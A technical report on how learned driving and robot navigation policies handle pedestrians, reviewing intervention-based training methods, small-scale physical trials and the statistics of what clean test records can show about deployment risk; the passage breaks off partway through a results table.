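# Learned driving and navigation around pedestrians: what small-scale real-world tests show about deployment risk

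## Learned driving policies, pedestrian encounters and the meaning of deployment risk

Learned driving means controlling a vehicle with software trained on examples or by trial and error, instead of programmed with hand-written rules. The trained software, called a learned policy, maps sensor readings to steering and speed. Companies run such policies in robotaxis and in private cars under a driver's supervision, and researchers run them on smaller robots that share pavements and corridors with people on foot. Pedestrians make the task hard because they are unprotected, can change direction within a step, and act partly in response to the vehicle. Since an immature policy can hurt someone, developers often begin with a small vehicle at walking speed and a few dozen encounters. They must then judge how much they can infer from those encounters about ordinary use.

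### From sensor readings to steering and speed

A policy runs in a loop. A camera supplies an image as a grid of brightness values, and a lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, supplies a cloud of points with distances. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums, with weights set by training, and the last layer outputs an action, such as a steering angle and a speed. Motors carry out the action and the vehicle moves, so the next reading comes from a slightly different place and each action affects the input to the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes some policies that set steering angle and acceleration directly and others that choose only a manoeuvre, such as yielding, and leave a conventional controller to execute it.

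For more than two decades most developers split driving into modules, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can train any one of these modules and write the others by hand, so a learned pedestrian detector can feed an entirely rule-based planner. Separate modules make debugging easier, because if the car does not stop for someone, engineers can use the logs to tell whether perception missed the person or the planner chose badly. The weakness is in the connections between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers may tune a detector to a score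 only weakly related to good planning, and that the planner may work from late or simplified information.

An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor input into driving output as a single task, so an error in the final steering command adjusts every layer back to the camera. The term is now used more loosely. Guan and colleagues also apply it to systems that keep internal maps or lists of objects, provided that training ties those parts to the final driving behaviour. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the industry's turn to end-to-end driving to 2024 and 2025; version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. When a modular vehicle has a near miss in a pedestrian test, the tester can usually diagnose the fault, but with a pure end-to-end network the tester may have only the vehicle's behaviour to go on. Some developers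 also train the network to report detected objects, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists as one way to make such models easier to interpret.

Imitation learning fits a policy to recordings of people driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each recorded image is paired with the steering and speed the human chose, and training adjusts the network's weights until its output matches. This produces competent ordinary driving fairly quickly. But good drivers mostly record good situations, so a small error takes the vehicle somewhere with few training examples, and the next error tends to be larger. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training or testing and those the policy meets later. It is a particular problem around pedestrians, because a demonstrator who always keeps well clear of people provides almost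 no examples of what to do half a metre from one.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The designer writes a reward, perhaps a little for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and the policy tries actions and receives rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy learns partly by colliding, so developers have good reason to do much of this training in simulation. Its behavior also depends heavily on the reward, and a reward that omits personal distance gives the policy no incentive to keep any. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation in end-to-end driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that developers commonly train by imitation first, then use reinforcement learning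 for rare and dangerous situations.

### Following, confronting and crossing

*Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (Bi, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) sorts a campus robot car's encounters with pedestrians into three kinds, and the same categories can be used for vehicles of any size.

In a following encounter, a pedestrian walks ahead in the same direction and the vehicle must stay behind at a safe distance. For example, a delivery robot might follow a man with a pushchair along a narrow pavement. The robot fails if it hits him, crowds him, loses its way or stalls. Following has no natural end, so Bi and colleagues timed how long it lasted before a human had to take over. For the other two kinds of encounter, they counted successful attempts.

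In a confronting encounter, the pedestrian walks towards the vehicle, which must go around or give way. The term doesn't imply hostility and covers, for example, a nurse and a hospital robot meeting head-on in a corridor. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) calls this a frontal approach and lists two failures for it, hitting the person and not getting through within the time limit. The second is easy to neglect because a robot that stops permanently whenever somebody appears has no collisions, even though it blocks the corridor.

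In a crossing encounter, the pedestrian's path crosses the vehicle's and one of them must yield, as when a child steps off the kerb in front of a turning car. The car fails if it hits the child, but also if it passes so close that the child has to jump back, or if it stops and doesn't set off again once the road is clear.

Contact alone is thus a coarse measure. Francis and colleagues recommend also recording how much of a journey the robot spends within a set distance of a person, commonly half a metre, and the shortest time to collision. Time to collision is the time left before impact if everyone keeps moving as they are. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains separate formulas for it. When both parties move along the same line, it is the gap between them divided by their relative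 speed. When their paths cross, it is the vehicle's distance from the other party's line of movement divided by the vehicle's own speed.

When a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is 3 metres from a pedestrian walking at 1.2, the time it has to react depends on the pedestrian's direction. If the robot is following the pedestrian, the gap closes at 0.3 metres per second, leaving ten seconds. If they are approaching head-on, it closes at 2.7 metres per second, leaving 1.1 seconds. If the pedestrian is crossing 3 metres ahead, the robot reaches the crossing line in 2 seconds. A policy that reacts half a second late may pass every following test and fail head-on, so pooling all three kinds of encounter into one success rate can hide that weakness.

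Interventions, in which a human supervisor takes control because a mistake seems likely, also make failures harder to count, because nobody can know whether the vehicle would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. A tester therefore has to state in advance whether an intervention counts as a failure. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ask for the same openness about retries, since a 90% success rate that includes second attempts is a weaker result than 90% on the first attempt.

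### Frequency, severity and exposure

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, in the wording that FAME's *Risk* (2025) reproduces for an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility. Deployment risk applies the idea to actual use. For each kind of harmful event one takes the frequency, multiplies it by the severity, and adds up the products:

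deployment risk = Σ (events of each kind ÷ exposure) × severity of that kind

A light robot that bumps a pedestrian's shin once in every thousand encounters poses far less risk than a car that hits pedestrians just as often, because a car is likely to cause much more serious injuries.

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, and the unit used to measure it affects how safe a policy appears. Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. On a campus with twenty encounters per mile, it fails once every 500 miles. On a road with one encounter every ten miles, it fails once every 100,000 miles. The failure rate per mile is 200 times lower on the road, even though the policy handles pedestrians no better there. Mileage is the usual unit for road fleets and is suited to measuring how much harm a fleet does, but the number of encounters is a better unit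 for judging how well a policy handles people.

The European Commission regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Its concept of operational safety also covers missed detections, so a car can be unsafe even when every component is working. In June, UN News (2026) reported UN rules that require manufacturers to show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and to monitor it after release.

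A "small-scale test" can mean a test with a scaled vehicle, one smaller than the vehicle it represents, such as a 1:10 model car. It can also mean a test with a small sample, which has too few encounters to measure a rare failure. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model car can run ten thousand encounters in a laboratory, and a full-size car can brake for a dummy five times. A small sample leaves the frequency of failure uncertain, but more trials reduce that uncertainty. A smaller vehicle changes the severity of an impact and may also change braking and people's reactions, and repeating the test does not correct for these differences.

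### What a clean record allows

Many small tests end without a collision. A short calculation shows how far above zero the true collision rate could still be.

Let p be the chance that the policy fails in any one encounter. It then gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The convention is to call it too surprising when it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the largest failure rate still compatible with the record solves

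(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Encounters without a failure | Exact upper limit on p | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Twenty clean encounters are therefore compatible with a policy that fails about one time in seven, but also with a nearly perfect one, because the bound is only an upper limit on p. Lowering it to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean encounters.

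Medical researchers call the result the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact form and gives an example where a tiny sample is enough. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of one cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, we can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because the harm is so common. Collisions with pedestrians ought to be far rarer, so by the same arithmetic driving tests need much larger samples to show that the collision rate is acceptably low.

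An exact upper bound on the failure rate can still be calculated when some trials fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses the standard bound, which for k failures in N trials is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. In twenty trials, one failure raises the 95% upper bound from 13.9% to 21.6%. *CORE-RL* also distinguishes the confidence level from the tolerable failure rate, which readers easily confuse. The confidence level, 95% here, describes the uncertainty of the measurement. The tolerable failure rate has to be decided separately, because statistics can't determine it.

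The bound rests on three assumptions, and small pedestrian tests strain all of them.

It assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty passes in one afternoon, with the same student walking the same line in the same light, are closer to one repeated trial than to twenty independent ones. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials with shared set-ups and operators are correlated in this way, and that one long run counts as a single trial however many decisions it contains.

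The trials must also match the conditions of use. Francis and colleagues report that robots with a good record around their developers later collided with visitors several times. A review afterwards found that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way. Running a thousand more trials with the same developers would have tightened the bound without making visitors any safer.

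Finally, the system must stay unchanged. Retraining produces a new policy with its own p, so the count starts again from zero. Gao and colleagues note that even changing how often the controller issues commands alters the system under test.

Even where all three hold, the testers must also have looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. A pedestrian test that logs only contact will record no failures even if many people had to jump out of the way.

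### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Small tests are still useful because a test can serve two purposes, and one needs much less data than the other. A single event is enough to show that a policy can fail. If a robot drives into a person in the third trial, the fault is real, even if the sample is small and the conditions were unusual. If a fault appears in each encounter with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty trials therefore have an 88% chance of catching a fault that appears in one encounter in ten, but only a 2% chance of catching one that appears in one in a thousand.

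Estimating a policy's success rate takes many trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 independent trials of each, and that is a large difference between two mediocre policies. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) also cautions that a policy with good expected performance may have an unacceptable tail of bad outcomes.

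The two purposes also call for different trials. Some of the researchers whom Francis and colleagues consulted favoured controlled laboratory scenarios, which are cheap and keep known faults from returning. Others preferred large studies among the public, which cost much more but reveal behaviour nobody had thought to stage. A tester looking for failures does well to choose the hardest situations available, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van in every trial. If the car fails in four trials out of ten, the 40% failure rate applies only to that situation. To turn it into a rate for deployment, one would have to know how often people step out from behind vans where the car will drive, which the test does not measure.

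## A campus robot car trained from human interventions

In 2018, Bi and three colleagues at the University of Rochester trained a radio-controlled car to drive itself along campus paths among pedestrians. The car was small enough to step over, and they tested each version of its policy in a small number of encounters. During training, a human took control when a mistake seemed likely, and the policy learned from the correction. The controller is primitive by present standards, but developers now apply versions of this training method to production cars.

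### The car and its two-level controller

The vehicle was an off-the-shelf Traxxas hobby car. It carried an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer that can run neural networks, with one camera facing forward and a webcam on each side. The researchers limited the throttle so that the car moved at 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second, both to match the pace of pedestrians and to cope with surprises during testing. The network processed ten images a second, so the car travelled 12 to 15 centimetres between decisions. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used a 1:10-scale truck about 33 centimetres long with the same computer and camera arrangement.

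The network steered the car using only the central camera, and the side cameras provided images for training. An image from the left camera looks much like what the central camera would see if the car had drifted left, so the researchers could pair it with a steering command adjusted to the right. This gave the network some examples of recovering from drift without a driver having to drift on purpose. The researchers also mirrored the images and steering commands to get more data.

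The controller has two levels. A meta-controller classifies the current image as one of four situations: no pedestrian, confronting, following or crossing. Each situation has its own sub-policy, which takes the same image and outputs a speed and a steering angle from a fixed set of values. All the networks share a base called ResNet, which had already learned to recognise edges and shapes from a large collection of photographs. The researchers retrained only its last few layers. The system does not predict how pedestrians will move, which Bi and colleagues saw as an advantage because earlier robots with hand-built pedestrian models could freeze in situations their designers had not foreseen.

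The training method assumes that a human driver's actions cluster around a single value for similar images. This is reasonable for following a path but doubtful when a person approaches the car head-on, because the driver can pass on either side. The demonstrations may then form two clusters, with the worst choice, driving straight ahead, between them.

### Errors that compound

The researchers first trained the car by behaviour cloning, using recordings of a human driving it around campus. The car still made mistakes in the areas where they had recorded the data, and it did worse elsewhere.

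Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had worked out how fast a copying policy's errors can build up once it strays from the expert's path. Let ε be the policy's chance of error per step in the situations the expert's driving produces, and let T be the number of steps. If one mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. In the worst case, a mistake at step t leads to mistakes at all the remaining T − t steps, so the expected total grows with T²ε. One minute at ten decisions a second is 600 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, Tε is 0.06 mistakes, while the worst-case limit T²ε is 36.

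More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much. Ross and colleagues found this with a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert drove extra laps, but the learned driver kept falling off at about the same rate, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. In a second game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The learner sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had never seen an example of how to get away.

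Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first drives and the learner copies, as in behaviour cloning. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action he or she would have taken. The learner retrains on all the old and new data and drives again. Each round adds more of the situations that the learner's own errors produce. In the racing game, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

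The mathematical guarantee improves too. The extra cost of the learned policy is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. When an expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, as when the car drifts towards the grass, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But no later driving can undo a collision with a pedestrian. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain copying.

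### Taking over and relabelling the moments before

DAgger lets a half-trained policy drive, which is harmless in a racing game but could injure someone on a campus path. Bi and colleagues considered that risk unacceptable. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point to a further problem with human experts. People steer by watching how the vehicle responds, so if it ignores their commands or obeys them only some of the time, they start to overcorrect and the labels get worse.

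The Rochester variant keeps a human in charge of safety and works as follows.

1. The car drives itself with its current policy. At each step the computer adds the latest image and action to a queue of fixed length and discards the oldest pair.
2. A human supervisor watches and takes over when the car seems likely to leave the path or hit something.
3. The program measures the difference between the human's action and the one the policy had just chosen. It spreads this error back over the queue, changing the recorded actions, and adds the relabelled images to the training data for that situation.
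4. The human steers the car out of trouble and hands back control, and a new queue begins.
5. After a round of driving, the researchers retrain the sub-policies on the enlarged data. They also retrain the meta-controller, using images in which it chose a different situation from the human.

Suppose the queue holds five images, half a second of driving, and the car is going straight when the supervisor steers 20 degrees to the left. If the correction grows linearly, the five earlier images receive new labels of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 degrees, and the image at the takeover receives 20. The policy learns to begin turning before the point where the human had to act. Bi and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential spreads and found that the linear one worked best. They relabeled the earlier images because the supervisor needs time to react and the mistake probably began several steps earlier.

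The method differs from HG-DAgger because it uses the moments before a takeover, whereas an HG-DAgger policy learns only from what the human does after taking control. Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a full-size MG car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over roughly a kilometre of driving, the policy trained by behaviour cloning collided once and left the road six times, and the policy trained by ordinary DAgger collided once and left the road once. The HG-DAgger policy did neither, though Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little data to give the comparison much statistical weight. They halted runs whenever a pedestrian or another vehicle entered the test area, so the test does not show how the car would behave around people.

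Later work supports the concern about delay. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of correction data that differed only in how late the expert stepped in. The humanoid earned about a fifth less reward when the expert intervened latest than when the expert intervened earliest. If the expert takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment, but it may not learn to stay on the path.

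It is harder to establish whether the relabelled actions are correct. They probably are when a car has drifted gradually, since a small early correction would have helped. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a hedge and the supervisor brakes, the images from half a second earlier show an empty path, and relabelling them teaches the car to slow down when no one is there. Zhu and colleagues had a related problem in a driving simulator. Their policy performed poorly when it treated all 30 steps before a takeover as bad. This suggests that those steps included both good and bad driving, which a fixed linear ramp cannot separate.

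### Twenty attempts, or eighty

Bi and colleagues write that they tested in four areas of campus excluded from their training data, marked in red on a map. The map's caption calls the red areas "training and testing areas", so the test roads may not have been entirely new. The team compared the cloned policy with policies from later rounds of intervention.

The car succeeded in a confronting encounter if it avoided the oncoming pedestrian, and in a crossing encounter if it stopped for the pedestrian. Bi and colleagues specify no minimum distance, so a stop ten centimetres from a pedestrian would presumably have counted. For path following and pedestrian following, they measured how long the car drove before the supervisor intervened.

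The chart captions contradict this account. The success chart's caption refers to pedestrian following and path following, while the timing chart's caption refers to confronting and crossing, on five roads instead of four. The text is more believable because following has no natural end at which to count a success. Someone probably swapped the captions by mistake.

The number of trials is also unclear. Bi and colleagues report "in total 20 attempts on four different roads" for each task and model, which would mean five per road, but the chart's caption can be read as 20 attempts on each road, or 80 in all. In the text, they give no success rates and say only that successes increased after each round of learning.

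Even a perfect score would have been compatible with a high failure rate. Under the zero-failure bound from the previous section (95% confidence, one-sided), the failure rate could be as high as 13.9% after 20 successes in 20 attempts, or 3.7% after 80 in 80. If the car met 50 pedestrians a day, those limits would correspond to about seven failures a day and about two. For a single road with five successes in five attempts, the limit is 45%, so the test could hardly have shown whether one road was more dangerous than another.

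Small samples also make it hard to compare one round with the next. Suppose one policy succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts and its successor in 17. Even if the two policies were equally good, a gain at least that large would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. A steady rise over several rounds, on both tasks, is better evidence than any single step, and there is little reason to doubt that the interventions helped. But the experiment is much more convincing as evidence that the method works at all than as a measurement of how often the final policy fails.

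### What a single image hides

Each network in the Rochester car processed one image at a time and kept no information from earlier images. A single image shows where a pedestrian is and often which way she is facing, but it does not show her speed and gives only indirect clues to her direction of movement.

Suppose the car is moving at 1.5 metres per second and a woman three metres ahead has her back to it. She may be walking away at 1.2 metres per second or may have just stopped, and the two cases can look almost identical in a single image. A tenth of a second later, the gap has shrunk by 3 centimetres if she is walking and 15 if she is standing, so her figure has grown by about 1% or about 5%. A network can detect that difference by comparing the two images. If it is given only the latest image, it cannot respond until she looks too close, and by then the car has used up part of its braking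 distance. The same limitation makes it hard to predict whether a person crossing will have cleared the path before the car arrives. Bi and colleagues used single images for simplicity and left the use of earlier observations to future work.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot to follow a person at about four metres in an empty car park. Each policy received the position and size of a box drawn around the person in the last five images, covering one second. Training involved about seven minutes of human supervision. The robot failed if it came within one metre, fell more than five metres behind or lost sight of the person. This is stricter than the Rochester measure for following, time without intervention, which does not record distance. The Rochester car would have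 scored well even if it followed too closely, as long as it did not alarm the supervisor.

In 20 trials in which the person suddenly stopped, the policies trained from interventions succeeded 85% of the time on the delivery robot and every time on the four-legged robot. Policies that had copied the same amount of human driving, without interventions, succeeded 45% and 80% of the time, respectively. In another test, the person walked off at a right angle, which nobody had done during training. On the four-legged robot, the policy trained from interventions succeeded every time, while the copying policy always failed. Peng and colleagues attribute this success partly to the history included in the policy's input, which let it infer where the person had gone.

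These samples are also small, and three failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 34%. If the two robots were equally good at handling sudden stops, the delivery robot would still have all three failures about 12% of the time by chance, so the trials do not establish that the four-legged robot handles them better than the four-wheeled one. The difference between no successes in 20 and 20 in 20 is far too large to be chance.

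The Rochester meta-controller chooses a sub-policy from a single image, which is a particular problem because the categories it must distinguish differ in motion. If it mistakes a crossing pedestrian for an empty path, control passes to a sub-policy that learned to stay on the path and had little reason to learn to stop for people. If it mistakes an approaching pedestrian for someone walking ahead in the same direction, the car tries to follow a person who is coming straight at it. The reverse mistake could make the car swerve around someone it should be following. In each case, the controller's error creates a distribution shift by giving the chosen sub-policy images unlike its training data, and nothing at the lower level can overrule the choice.

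Some scenes also fit more than one category, but the meta-controller can select only one sub-policy at a time. For example, the car may be following a student when another pedestrian crosses between them.

Bi and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the meta-controller. Even a low error rate could matter, because the meta-controller makes ten choices a second. If it were wrong on 1% of images and the errors were independent, it would have a 26% chance of making at least one wrong choice during a three-second encounter. One wrong choice moves the car only 12 to 15 centimetres, and the next may correct it. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an image that leads to a wrong choice will probably resemble the next few. Ten wrong choices in a row would move the car more than a metre.

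### Time without intervention

In the follow-up paper, Bi and colleagues call time without intervention a "standard measure" of progress in autonomous driving and treat it as equal to the time the vehicle would have driven successfully with no supervisor present. The measure is attractive because it needs only a stopwatch and rises as the policy improves. But it also depends on the supervisor, and heavily so near pedestrians.

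A takeover prevents the tester from seeing whether the car would have hit someone, so safer supervision makes the test less informative about collisions. Suppose a supervisor takes over in 10 encounters out of 100 and the car hits nobody in the other 90. Without the supervisor there might have been ten collisions or none, and timing the runs more carefully cannot narrow that range. An anxious supervisor who acts whenever the car comes within two metres of a person will record short times between takeovers even for a competent policy, while a relaxed one will record long times for a worse policy, at greater risk to the pedestrians.

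Supervisors also behave inconsistently. The people supervising a simulated car for Zhu and colleagues sometimes reacted too slowly, and sometimes noticed a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to trust a policy more as it improves. If they do, the time between interventions will increase by more than better driving alone would explain.

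An intervention is not firm evidence that the robot made a mistake. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and corrected them when they seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, as measured against a near-optimal reference. The tasks did not involve driving, and people may judge an imminent collision better than they judge a robot's progress, so the percentages for driving could be different. Still, the results suggest that a count of interventions includes a fair number of false alarms.

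The length of each takeover also affects how often takeovers happen. *AURA* (2026), a study of people sharing control with a robot in city streets, compared takeovers lasting a fifth of a second with takeovers of one, two and three seconds. Longer takeovers were less frequent, because the human was already in control when the next problem arose. A supervisor who is slow to hand back the controls can therefore make the robot's record look better.

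The length of the road also limited the Rochester tests. Bi and colleagues compared the car's times with the time a person needs to walk from one end to the other, and no run could continue past the end of the road. Two policies that both reach the end look equally good, even if one would have failed ten metres further on. The bound for clean records also applies to durations. If takeovers occur at a steady average rate, t seconds without one put the 95% upper limit on that rate at about 3/t. Five clean runs of 80 seconds each, or 400 seconds in total, would still be compatible with an average of one takeover every 133 seconds.

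In both Rochester papers, the amount of new training data shrank from round to round, and in the first it levelled off after about five rounds. Because the method stores data only around interventions, measuring the data is another way of counting interventions and has the same weaknesses. This decline is the only result the 2020 paper reports for the physical truck among pedestrians. The paper's driving results come from a simulator in which the car shared the road with 80 other vehicles. Adding the relabelled moments before each takeover improved driving in the simulator. This supports the training method, but how the truck handles pedestrians remains as uncertain as it was in 2018.

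### From a model car to a road vehicle

Seven years after the first Rochester paper, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a larger vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. They call it an unmanned ground vehicle and mention a steering wheel and pedals, but they don't give its model, weight or dimensions. Its computer detected obstacles with lidar and gave the driving policy 240 distance readings, the vehicle's speed and lane position, and the next 30 points on the route. The policy set steering and acceleration ten times a second.

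Their method, H-DSAC, combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning and uses no hand-written reward. When the supervisor takes over, the human's action receives a value of +1 and the action it replaced receives −1. For all other steps, the learning rule sets an action's value to the value expected at the next step, scaled down slightly. A state that tends to lead to a takeover therefore gets a low value, and the state before it gets a weaker version of the same penalty. This is similar to the queue in the Rochester car, but here the data determine how far back the penalty extends. The network also estimates how uncertain each value is.

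Training lasted 100,000 steps. Li and colleagues say this took about two hours, although at ten steps a second it would take two hours and 47 minutes. For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle behaved almost at random and the supervisor took over often. Takeovers then declined until about step 40,000, when the vehicle could drive straight but unsteadily. At around step 50,000 the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped. It had fallen again by step 60,000, about 17 minutes later, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route unaided.

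The jump shows that the earlier decline had little to do with pedestrians. The fall in takeovers per step up to step 40,000 showed only that the policy was getting safer on a quiet road. Takeovers per pedestrian encounter would have been a better measure, but Li and colleagues do not report how many pedestrians the vehicle met in training or testing. Without that number, the later decline is also hard to interpret. The policy may have learned to deal with people, or fewer people may have been walking there in the final hour.

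The paper doesn't report the number of test runs either. Its results are seven illustrated situations on two routes, two of which involve pedestrians. The vehicle avoids one pedestrian during a left turn, and slows and stops for another who is crossing. Both encounters took place on the route used for training. On the second route, meant to test whether the driving would carry over to new roads, the illustrations show an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy junction. There is therefore less countable evidence on pedestrian encounters for this larger, better-equipped vehicle than for the Rochester toy car. The policy's listed inputs also don't include the speeds of other road users, so it may have had similar difficulty to the Rochester car in telling a walking person from a standing one.

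The simulated tests of H-DSAC are easier to assess. On roads with traffic and obstacles, the policy reached its destination in 83% of test episodes and averaged 0.31 collisions per episode, compared with 0.39 for the human demonstrations. A policy can therefore finish most of its journeys and still hit things regularly.

By late 2026 the same idea had reached production cars. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 recorded takeovers from cars driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai under human supervision. Citing the second Rochester paper, they note that drivers often correct a mistake too late. To address this, they take the path the human drove after the takeover and start it between half a second and two and a half seconds earlier. Some of the shifted paths ran off the drivable road, so a second network scores them alongside the car's own plans.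 The best path replaces the recorded driving only if it scores clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time in the seconds before takeovers. When they loosened the rule so that replacements became more than twice as common, performance fell slightly.

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained policy in computer reconstructions of 587 scenes from other takeover recordings. The original policy passed the automatic checks, which included a check for collisions, in 70.9% of scenes. Retraining it to copy the human corrections directly raised the pass rate to 75.3%, and retraining it with the new method raised the rate to 81.6%. In one scene, a pedestrian enters the car's path. The original policy brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hits the person, while the retrained policy brakes earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and nearly stops. They give no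 separate success rate for pedestrians.

Reconstruction also partly solves the problem of the missing outcome, because it lets the policy continue past the moment when a human took over. The original policy's result of 70.9% suggests that many takeovers did not prevent a collision. This is plausible, since over a third of the recorded takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn. But the other road users in these scenes repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If a pedestrian stepped back because the human driver braked, she will also step back in the reconstruction, even if the policy keeps going.

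## Small robots among pedestrians on pavements and indoors

Vehicle size matters much less when the robot being tested is the one that will be deployed. Delivery robots and robot dogs are small and slow in service too, so their braking distances and the force of a bump carry over from the trial. The remaining doubt is mostly about how many encounters the testers staged, where, and with whom. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, ran 20 physical trials of each of three controllers and published the counts, so readers can check how strong the evidence is.

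### Training on walking tours

Ten times a second, the policy receives a summary of the robot's surroundings, called the state, rather than camera images. One part is a map of the 20 by 20 metres around the robot, divided into 10-centimetre squares, each scored for whether the robot can walk there. Another part lists the positions and velocities of up to 20 pedestrians within ten metres. The rest of the state is the goal and the robot's previous command. The velocities show whether a person ahead is walking or standing still, which the Rochester car could not get from a single image.

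This summary is simple enough to extract from ordinary video. The researchers collected 44 first-person walking tours of city streets and used 25 of them for training. Existing vision programs estimated distances, marked the walkable ground and tracked the people, which yielded 6,075 usable clips of 20 seconds each. In each clip, a simulated robot starts near the person filming and must reach a point at least 15 metres further along that person's route. The pedestrians move exactly as they did in the video, while the policy controls the robot. The computer only has to shift the map and the pedestrians' positions to the robot's viewpoint, so it doesn't need to draw new images. A training run of 100 million steps, or about 116 days of continuous movement, took 26 hours.

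The policy learned by reinforcement, earning 5 points for reaching the goal, losing 5 for a collision, and gaining or losing small amounts for progress and smoothness. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy to copy the movements of the people filming. In 2,155 clips from cities absent from the training data, the copying policy hit a pedestrian 32.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the reinforcement learning policy. The copying policy had seen no examples of recovering from mistakes, a problem that behaviour cloning also had on the Rochester campus.

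The reward does not account for personal distance. When the researchers added a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of people, pedestrian collisions rose to 11.5% and the robot spent more than twice as long inside that distance. They do not explain why the penalty had the opposite of the expected effect.

Failures also clustered by place. A version with longer training failed in 159 of the test clips, and 46 of those failures came from two of the 19 test videos, one of a Zurich shopping street with trams and cyclists and the other of an evening walk in Paris. A test in one or two places could easily miss the places where the policy does badly.

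### Twenty trials of each controller

For the physical trials, the team used a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, in one indoor and one outdoor setting. The robot had to walk to a goal eight to ten metres away in five scripted encounters with pedestrians. The team tested each controller twice on every encounter in each setting. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 metres of a person. This rule is more exact than the one used for the Rochester car.

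The first controller was the policy trained on replayed pedestrians. The second had the same design but was trained with pedestrians who reacted to the robot, their movements generated by a neural network called Trajectron++. The third was MPPI, a conventional planner that samples many possible short paths and favours those that score best.

| Controller | Indoors | Outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
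| Policy trained with replayed pedestrians | 9/10 | 10/10 | 19/20 |
| Policy trained with reactive pedestrians | 7/10 | 8/10 | 15/20 |
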